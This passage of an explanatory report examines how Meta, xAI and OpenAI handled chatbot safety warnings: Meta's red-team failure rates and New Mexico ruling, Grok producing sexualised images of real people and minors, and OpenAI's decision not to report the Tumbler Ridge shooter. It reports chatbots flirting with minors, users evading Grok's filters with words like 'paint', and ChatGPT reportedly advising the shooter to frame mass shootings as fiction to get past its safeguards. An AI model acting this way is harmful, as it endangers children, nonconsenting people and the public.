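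Markey also complained that the Standards contained examples involving children although Meta bars young children from its platforms. That objection is weaker, because children lie about their age and the guidance has to cover them; the problem with the examples was what they allowed.

In a blog post, software developer Willison (2025) calls the confidentiality of the Standards understandable but frustrating, because such documents are some of the best evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave. Secrecy also kept the Standards from the people most likely to object to them. Meta removed the passages on children within weeks after a journalist read them.

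### The red-team report of June 2025

Meta's own testers had been finding serious faults that summer. On 16 February 2026, at a trial in New Mexico over child safety on Meta's platforms, the computer scientist Damon McCoy described an internal red-team report dated 6 June 2025. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported the results:

| Type of test | Failure rate |
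|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy testified that, given how severe some of the conversations were, the chatbot was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to". He was not neutral. According to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), he co-directs the centre and had co-written an earlier study of Instagram that came up at the trial. But the figures came from Meta, so his view of the company affects only how he interpreted them.

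Meta replied that it had not launched the product. If it held the product back because of these results, they reached someone who had the power to stop a launch and did so. The high failure rates would then be evidence that the company's testing worked.

McCoy's complaint covered more than one product, though. *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports that he cited internal documents when he told the court that Meta had released its chatbot features without proper testing. He and Meta could both be right, because Meta had released AI companions in early 2024, more than a year before the red-team report. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* found that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users of any age. Holding back a different product in 2025 would have protected its future users but not the teenagers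 already talking to the older chatbots.

The report would still matter for those teenagers if the unreleased product shared a model, filters or training guidance with the chatbots they were using. Outsiders would need the model's name and version to know which products the failure rates apply to.

They also need to know how the testers defined a failure. In June 2025, the Standards still allowed romantic conversations with children. If the red team scored answers against the Standards, a chatbot that flirted with a child would have passed, and the 66.8% would leave out the behaviour that caused the scandal two months later. If the red team used the stricter policy Stone described, it may have failed the model for answers Meta had told its trainers to accept.

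### Reading a failure rate

A red team's failure rate is the share of its tests in which the model gave an unacceptable answer. Testers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so the rate measures how often the model fails in difficult conversations, which may be rare in ordinary use. To estimate how often users get an unacceptable answer, a company has to multiply the failure rate for each kind of conversation by the number of such conversations, then add the results.

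The figures below are invented, for a chatbot that has ten million conversations with teenagers each month.

| Kind of conversation (invented) | Conversations a month | Failure rate | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager tries to start a romance | 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 |
| Question about dieting | 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 |
| Everything else | 9,595,000 | 0.001% | about 96 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 0.07% | about 7,096 |

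The red team would report a failure rate of 60% for romance, but only about one conversation in 1,400 would go wrong overall. A newspaper would mislead parents if it told them the chatbot fails six times in ten.

The company should still act. The fault will produce 3,000 romantic or sexual conversations with minors every month until the company fixes it. These might involve 3,000 teenagers once each, or a hundred teenagers who come back almost every day. The hundred would probably be in more danger, but they would not show up in an average over all users.

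The dieting row shows the opposite risk. A 1% failure rate would look excellent in a red-team report, but dieting questions produce more failures than romance does because teenagers ask them so often. A team that ranked faults by failure rate alone would fix the dieting fault last. Severity also matters, and a company might reasonably fix the romance fault first even though it causes fewer failures.

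The number of conversations of each kind is hard to know. Before a launch, there are no user conversations to count. Afterwards, the company has to rely on software that sorts conversations, and the software may miss the same problems as the guidance. If it followed the old Standards, it would not flag romantic chats with minors, and the company might conclude that these chats almost never went wrong. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in New Mexico, made a similar criticism of Meta's published figures on rule-breaking posts. He testified that they reflected the company's "own ability to detect problems" rather than how common the problems were.

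Comparing two companies' failure rates is also risky, because one red team may have written harder prompts. Giving several chatbots the same prompts avoids this problem. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) cites a *WIRED* report that Meta's contractors posed as minors and asked rival chatbots about suicide, sex, drugs and eating disorders. Meta defended the work as safety benchmarking. Such a test can show which chatbot handles those prompts best, but not how often real teenagers get a harmful answer from any of them.

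### What safety staff asked for in 2024

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, before the company released its AI companions. His office later obtained internal e-mails and messages about the companions, and these became public on 26 January 2026. LexisNexis carries Reuters' account of the filing, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*.

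Safety staff objected before or around the release. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to make romantic AI characters who were under 18 for adult users. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block these characters because they sexualised minors.

Senior management may have sided with them on that point. In February, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing reported in a message that Zuckerberg thought adults should not be able to use such characters for romance, and that he wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship", and to let adults have racier conversations.

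The messages suggest that staff had less success getting protections for real teenagers. In March 2024, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. One said that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back, "stating Mark decision".

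The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage chatbots for romance.

The filing cites no message or memo by Zuckerberg. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) quotes a reader's warning that a manager who says the chief executive made a decision may be lying to get his own way. The blog accepts this but argues that Meta released the chatbots to teenagers regardless of who made the decision.

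The uncertainty was probably a problem inside Meta too. The employee who argued unsuccessfully for parental controls had only the word of the generative AI group's leaders that Zuckerberg had rejected the controls. A written decision with Zuckerberg's name and reasons would have let Meta's safety staff check what he had rejected and respond.

The messages also make it harder to believe that the passages in the Standards were just a mistake. If staff were building romance chatbots for under-18s in March 2024, guidance that allowed romance with minors would have fitted the plan. However, the evidence is second-hand, and Reuters' account of the plan does not mention children as young as some in the Standards' examples.

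Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried in an e-mail that sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". If he was right, the average in the invented example would no longer be reassuring. If a fifth of the ten million monthly conversations were attempts at romance, instead of one in 2,000, the chatbot would fail 1.2 million times a month at the same 60% failure rate. When a product is sold as a companion, a romantic message is more like normal use than an attack, so the red team's failure rate may be much closer to the rate users encounter.

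### The pause and the verdict

On 23 January 2026, ten days before the trial began, Meta announced that it would stop teenagers everywhere from using its AI characters, chatbots with personalities that users create. *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in an update to an old blog post and called the pause temporary. Meta planned a version for teenagers with parental controls, limited to topics such as sport and education. Safety staff had been asking for parental controls almost two years earlier.

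The timing suggests the trial influenced the decision, but Meta was also under pressure from Congress and the press. It had already added rules for teenagers' chatbot use after the Reuters story in August 2025.

The trial had two parts, and neither was mainly about chatbots. From February to March, a jury considered whether Meta had misled users about the risks of its platforms. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury based its penalty on the number of people under 18 in the state who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. That is about sixteen hours of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Fortune (2026) puts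 at $201 billion.

In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. In his 6 August ruling, he compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. He also found that the company had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit.

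Several of the findings he relied on came from Meta's own staff. A 2019 internal document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. In 2020, an employee wrote that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. He cited McCoy on design features that Meta's staff considered addictive but did not mention the red-team report, so his ruling doesn't settle whether McCoy or Meta was right about it.

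The judge also found fault with how Meta passed evidence to the police. Companies report suspected child abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards the reports to investigators. The commander of New Mexico's investigators testified that his staff needed a warrant to read about 75% of Meta's reports because nobody at Meta had reviewed them first. He called most of them "junk tips". Automated reporting gets cases out of the company quickly but leaves overstretched investigators to find the serious ones. Meta argued that the police's lack of resources was a separate cause of the harm. The judge disagreed and ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new abuse imagery involving New Mexico users before sending it.

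### What the judge ordered on chatbots

Chatbots take up four of the ruling's 201 numbered paragraphs. The judge wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how adolescents get around its safety tools, but showed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as intended. He found that malicious or mischievous use was "reasonably expected". A company that accepts this can't dismiss a red team's results just because the testers misused the chatbot.

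He ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also prevent adults there from using its chatbots to simulate or discuss romantic or sexualised interactions with minors. The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

The order protects teenagers only in New Mexico, where Meta had about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in 2024. It may not cover every Meta chatbot in the state, because the judge excluded WhatsApp from his orders, reasoning that it does not recommend content or strangers to its users. WhatsApp also offers chatbots. The judge's reasoning has little to do with them, but the exclusion, read literally, leaves them outside the ban.

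Meta said it would appeal. Huamani and Schuettler (*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026) quote the company as "confident in our record of protecting teens online" and report that Meta has no deadline for introducing the safeguards. Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to Source NM. A $25 billion penalty against Meta in October 2026 (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026) came from a separate case about Facebook users' privacy.

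If the chatbot order survives, Meta will have to decide what counts as a romantic conversation and how to test for one. The judge set numbers for some other duties, such as a 48-hour limit for reviewing reports of child exploitation, but set no test or failure rate for chatbots. Taken literally, the order to "prevent" these conversations allows no failures, and no red team could confirm that there are none. The judge refused the state's request for an independent monitor because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure. Instead, Meta must report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if it finds a breach. The staff who write the new guidance will again have to say which replies to a fourteen-year-old are acceptable, and the order does not require them to publish their examples.

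## Grok: warnings that had to cross from X to xAI

Meta trained its chatbots and ran the apps that carried them, but Elon Musk's chatbot Grok involved two companies. xAI developed Grok and its image tool, while X, the social network Musk had bought as Twitter in 2022, showed many of the pictures to the public. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including some who appeared to be children. Former staff say X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that something like this could happen.

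### Two companies, three versions of Grok

xAI and X Corp., which runs X, each had their own safety staff and written rules. Since March 2025 they had been sister companies under one parent, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It describes three versions of the chatbot:

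| Version | Who ran it | Who could see a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on X, a chatbot inside the network | X Corp. | The user, and anyone with a link the user shared |
| @Grok, an account that answers when users tag it | xAI | Everyone, if the thread was public |
| The separate Grok app and website | xAI | The user, and anyone with a link the user shared |

xAI gave @Grok the ability to make pictures in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. In July it introduced a new model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to xAI's website, where Grok altered the picture, and they could then post the result on X.

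A fault in xAI's model could reach the public as posts on X. X's staff could remove a post, but they needed xAI to change the model. People who worked on X and xAI told CNN that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted (Gold, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*).

### What the policy prohibited and what staff labelled

xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited showing real people "in a pornographic manner" and sexualising or exploiting children. Grok plainly did the second. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found requests to put minors in erotic positions with sexual fluids on their bodies, and Grok complied (Gold's report again). The policy was less clear about a woman whom Grok had put in a string bikini without her consent, because a reviewer might not call the picture pornographic. X's own rules allowed pornography.

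Instructions inside xAI had also become more permissive. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI at first told staff to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so as not to teach Grok to produce it. By summer 2025, one person who worked on the image generator had been told it was fine to label AI-made nudes. The same person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That figure is one anonymous worker's recollection, but it describes a period months before the scandal.

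Virginia's attorney general, who sued Musk's companies in November 2026, also cites the system prompt that xAI published for Grok. According to the lawsuit, as reported in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), the prompt instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. Meta's working instructions were likewise looser than its strict policy.

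### Why X's filter could not recognise the pictures

Platforms have typically looked for child abuse images with software that reduces each uploaded picture to a short code, a kind of fingerprint, and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures that people have already identified as illegal. This matching is quick and seldom flags an innocent picture, but it can only find pictures already in the database.

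Suppose a man takes a girl's school photograph from her mother's account and asks Grok to put her in underwear. The database of child abuse images contains neither the original, which is harmless, nor the altered picture, which Grok has just made. If someone reports the altered picture and a reviewer confirms that it is illegal, X can add its fingerprint to the database and block further copies, but the man can ask for another version, which will have a new fingerprint. The database also doesn't protect adult women, because it covers only images of children.

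A company needs an image classifier to catch a new picture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that a company can build a check that looks for a child in an image and makes the model more cautious. He said such checks slow the service, need more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. xAI was better placed than X to run one because it had the request and the original photograph before anyone saw the result, while X might never see a picture made in the separate app.

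One of Gold's sources questioned whether xAI still used tools from two outside companies, Thorn and Hive, to look for abuse images. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, but that does not show what xAI was using.

### What former staff described

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people said that X's safety teams had warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might be illegal. Two also said that the teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the *Post*'s detailed questions.

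xAI had few people to receive a warning. Its AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI. That comparison may exaggerate the shortage, because the team worked to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, while a small group of senior staff shared responsibility for other harms. Three of those senior staff announced in early December that they were leaving. Gold names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety, Norman Mu, who led a team on safety training, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Neither news report explains why they left. Their departures may have slowed xAI's response in late December, but Grok had been undressing people since the spring, while they were still there.

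According to Gold, the news site The Information reported in November 2025 that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. It also reported that staff feared Grok's image tool would spread illegal or harmful pictures.

### How many pictures

Three outside groups or researchers tried to measure the output.

| Who measured | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
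| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Analysed more than 20,000 random images and 50,000 requests | 53% of images of people showed someone in minimal clothing, and 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours in early January | Examined the images @Grok posted on X | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit | 29 December to 8 January | Estimated a total for the 11 days | About 3 million sexualised images, of which 23,000 appeared to show children |

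Oh's count comes from Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center's estimate works out to about 11,000 images an hour, well above Oh's figure, though different days and definitions could explain the gap. AI Forensics' 2% amounts to about 400 pictures of people who looked 18 or younger, some of which may not have been sexual or shown minors.

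The counts also can't show who had consented. Copyleaks, which detects AI-made content, found that the trend may have started with adult performers who asked Grok for sexual pictures of themselves to use as advertising. Other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who had never appeared to consent.

The scale is unclear from the companies' own figures. X told the Canadian commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse or non-consensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it could not reliably produce such a breakdown for the separate app and website. The commissioner took no position on the total but concluded that such images had been present.

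### Restrictions and Musk's response

X and xAI told the commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December, when they became aware of the problem. They blamed "adversarial users" who got past the safeguards with innocent-seeming words such as "paint" or "floss". In early January, xAI limited image-making to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that it was blocking all X users from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

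By 13 and 14 January, people in minimal clothing appeared in close to 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled, down from more than half. Most of that fall came before the announcement, so the earlier limit or a loss of interest among users may have caused it. For the later block, X had promised to stop such pictures where they were illegal, with xAI doing the same in its app, but the *Post* found that people in the United States could still make them in the app. In June, *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

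Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which doesn't rule out sexualised pictures of children in underwear. He said Grok would refuse illegal requests and xAI would fix any "adversarial hacking" immediately. He warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Earlier, when users were mostly asking for pictures of people in bikinis, he had reposted some of himself and others.

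### What regulators have found

Canada's privacy commissioner ruled in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law because they had not obtained valid consent from the people in the pictures. The commissioner rejected the companies' argument that users were primarily responsible, since the companies had built the tool and offered it commercially. Grok's image tool also launched without proper safeguards, according to a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The commissioner cannot issue orders. The companies disagreed with the findings but promised quarterly reports and independent audits.

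British law also treats the two companies differently. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made in xAI's separate app, because the Online Safety Act does not generally cover pictures a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. The British data protection regulator is investigating both companies. By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued a provisional decision, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

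The European Commission has not reached a decision either. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough connected to it.

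Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, and Virginia called the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature" in its lawsuit. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such images have no place on X or in Grok and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. Both lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about what executives knew.

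### Did the warnings fail to arrive, or did leaders reject them?

Better handoffs would have helped only if the warnings never reached someone willing to act on them. If Musk and his executives understood the danger and went ahead anyway, warning them sooner would only have brought an earlier refusal, like the one Twitter's policy team received in 2020.

Some evidence suggests that warnings got lost. X's staff did not know whom to tell at xAI, and three likely recipients were leaving. The companies' statement that they became aware on 28 December is also consistent with this. But that date suits the companies, and it is hard to reconcile with what was already public. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok undressing real women drew more than 27 million views. The worker who labelled xAI's images had seen such requests since the spring, so someone inside xAI already knew about the problem, but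 no public evidence shows whether that information reached anyone in charge.

Other evidence suggests that Musk heard at least the general concern and preferred fewer restrictions. A source with knowledge of X told Gold that staff had consistently raised Grok's inappropriate content "internally and to Musk". A source with knowledge of xAI said that, at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, Musk was "really unhappy" about limits on the image and video generator. In spring 2025, xAI had asked some staff to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual material. Two people said Musk was also promoting a measure of how many seconds users spent with Grok. Branch (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* that the harm was foreseeable because Grok had produced non-consensual sexual images as early as August 2024. Branch works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, but the earlier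 incidents were public.

None of this proves that Musk knowingly accepted pictures of undressed children or of real women. The concerns that reached him were about inappropriate content in general. In January he said that Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", and he may have wanted looser rules for invented people without knowing how readily Grok undressed real ones. Seeing a figure like the labeller's 90% might have changed his mind. He probably knew the general risk and accepted it, but it is much less clear whether he or anyone else with authority at xAI had seen the specific evidence. The case against him rests on a few anonymous sources. Dated messages from X's safety teams, with the replies, could settle much of it.

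Understaffing doesn't clearly support either explanation. A warning is more likely to be missed when only two or three people can receive it, but executives decide how many people to hire. After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff.

If the warnings did get lost, xAI could easily have prevented that by naming one person to receive X's reports and requiring an answer within a day or two. X could also have given its safety team the power to suspend @Grok. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that @Grok was in many ways "like any other user account on X", and X suspends users' accounts for breaking its rules. The power to suspend @Grok would have given X some protection against a bad decision at xAI, but not against one by Musk, who controlled both companies.

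## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooter: from account ban to police referral

In June 2025, a finding about a ChatGPT user reached people at OpenAI who could act on it, and the company banned the user without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot and killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

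### The flag, the ban and the second account

Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged her account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described these steps in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026).

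About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some saw signs that real violence might follow and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to the police. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and that Van Rootselaar's activity had not met that standard.

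OpenAI described the policy slightly differently to the public in 2025. Reviewers could refer conversations that amounted to "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. That wording did not require them to do so.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not detect her. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) when it learned of the attack. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then told the police about it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the ban became public about ten days after the shooting.

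OpenAI and the people suing it agree that the company flagged and banned the shooter's account and that she had a second one, but they dispute who decided not to call the police and how ChatGPT responded to her.

### Who decided not to call the police

O'Leary's letter does not mention any disagreement among staff. The families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Thirty people who were present, including students and teachers, filed complaints on 2 September. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), these plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the RCMP, and that the global affairs team overruled it. Global affairs handles public relations and public policy under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist.

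British Columbia's government sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 21 September and gave a different version of events. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) describes that version. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had already responded to the claims about Lehane.

| Who says it | Who made the decision | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
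| Plaintiffs of 2 September | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | "Information and belief" |
| British Columbia | Altman and other leaders | Whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal* |
| OpenAI, through Kwon | Not Lehane | Kwon's own statement |

Lawyers write "on information and belief" when a plaintiff thinks something is true but has no first-hand knowledge of it. The province's claim relies on people who spoke to the *Journal*, so it doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's report.

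Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself, and that political and public relations factors play no part. But in the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say who made the decision or deny that investigators recommended a referral.

If Kwon is right about the reporting lines, OpenAI already kept its investigators apart from its public policy staff, much as the Oversight Board had advised Meta to do. But reporting lines don't show who joined a particular discussion. Messages from June 2025 would be much better evidence of that, and the plaintiffs will probably see them only if their cases go forward.

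The two sides may also be describing the same judgement. According to the plaintiffs, the investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people". OpenAI's rule also required the risk to be imminent. An investigator could believe that an attack was likely some day but have no evidence of when. If managers refused the referral for that reason, they were applying the company's rule, and the main fault was in the rule. If someone refused in order to protect the company's image, a better rule might not have changed the decision.

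### The lawsuits and the chat logs

OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits in September, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (7 December 2026) describes the company's main arguments. OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It has also argued that another court, presumably in Canada, would be more suitable for the cases. Bot Mutiny found no hearing date for the motion to dismiss.

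The province wants damages to cover costs such as a replacement school. It also wants an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its premier, David Eby, has accused the company of walking away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province also complained that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history.

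On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and privacy law, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the media had already published many of the conversations. Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and most of their related briefs publicly on 8 December, but allowed them to black out instructions for making weapons and references to third parties. The order did not release the complete logs, and the two sides still had to negotiate how much of them to seal.

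*Mother Jones* magazine had published some of Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT in the autumn. It reported that the chatbot had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional, and that it had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested improvements. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

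Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot that refuses 1,800 requests may still grant a few dangerous ones. OpenAI's figure would be more informative alongside the number of similar requests ChatGPT answered. So many refusals to one person are also a warning sign, but a useful one only if someone tells the staff who review user accounts.

### Recognising a banned user who returns

Some of ChatGPT's cautious replies came after the ban. The plaintiffs claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content. OpenAI disputes this and says she received a string of "safe completions", replies designed to help only as far as is safe. The company says she then wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

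OpenAI had closed her first account in June, so she was presumably using the second. ChatGPT was handling her messages with special care while, according to OpenAI, nobody at the company knew it had already banned her. A reviewer who saw both accounts' histories would have had more reason for concern than one who saw only one of them.

A company can try to match a new account to a banned one by its phone number, payment card, device or network address. Users can change most of these, so strict matching would miss anyone who took a little care. Looser matching would ban some innocent people, such as relatives who may share some of these details with the banned user. OpenAI has described its own system only in general terms. It found the second account once it had a name to look for, which suggests that the account contained identifying details the system had failed to connect to the banned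 one.

O'Leary promised stronger detection that would prioritise the most dangerous offenders. That would be a sensible use of limited staff, although the company can prioritise only people whose danger it recognised when it banned them. Better detection also requires keeping former customers' personal details.

### How false alarms multiply

A company with a high threshold for referring users to the police will stay silent about some people who go on to attack, while a low threshold will lead it to report people who were never going to hurt anyone. Because planned attacks are very rare, the harmless people reported can far outnumber the attackers missed, even when the company's checks are accurate.

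Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and this year 50 of them will discuss a real attack they are planning. These figures and those in the table are invented. The company's software flags 45 of the 50, but it also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, which is 100,000 people. Human reviewers then choose which of the 100,045 flagged users to refer to the police.

| Threshold (invented) | Planners referred | Other people referred | Planners missed | Share of referrals that are correct |
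|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 100 | 30 | 1 in 6 |
| Middle | 36 | 1,000 | 14 | 1 in 29 |
| Low | 40 | 5,000 | 10 | 1 in 126 |

With the high threshold, the reviewers clear 99.9% of the people whom the software wrongly flagged, yet five out of six referrals are mistaken. The middle threshold reaches 16 more planners and adds 900 mistaken referrals, or about 56 for each additional planner. The low threshold reaches only four more planners than the middle one and adds 1,000 mistaken referrals for each. Someone could reasonably support the first change and oppose the second.

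The company can also reduce both kinds of mistake by judging cases better, for example by giving reviewers the whole conversation or asking a psychologist about the hardest cases. Reviewers will never see the five planners whom the software doesn't flag, whatever the threshold. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would also periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

### The case for a high threshold

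In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight but opposes a lower threshold for reporting users to police. He argues that regulating a chatbot's answers is very different from making companies monitor what users write and report more of it. A duty to monitor and report would presumably extend to e-mails, text messages and documents that people store online. Geist would judge OpenAI by its procedures and whether it followed them, which depends on the disputed discussion in June 2025.

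People also write about violence for ordinary reasons, such as working on a crime novel, trying to understand the news, or being angry with someone they will never hurt. A person frightened by their own violent thoughts might stop discussing them with a chatbot or anyone else for fear of a police visit. Dangerous users might move to a service that reports less. Van Rootselaar said she would switch just because ChatGPT's answers had become more cautious.

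A mistaken referral can do serious harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and even a calm visit can damage a person's reputation at work or in a small town. Poor referrals also waste police time, as Meta's unreviewed reports did in New Mexico.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a disputed arrest in Brazil that resulted from one of OpenAI's referrals. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The police accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and forbade him to approach his son.

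The farmer's lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the police lacked evidence they needed. The missing replies might show that the chatbot had suggested a violent story, or that it had urged him to get help and he had persisted. OpenAI linked to a report of the arrest as an example of the good its referrals do. The public evidence does not establish whether the referral saved a child or put an innocent man in jail.

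### The case for a lower threshold

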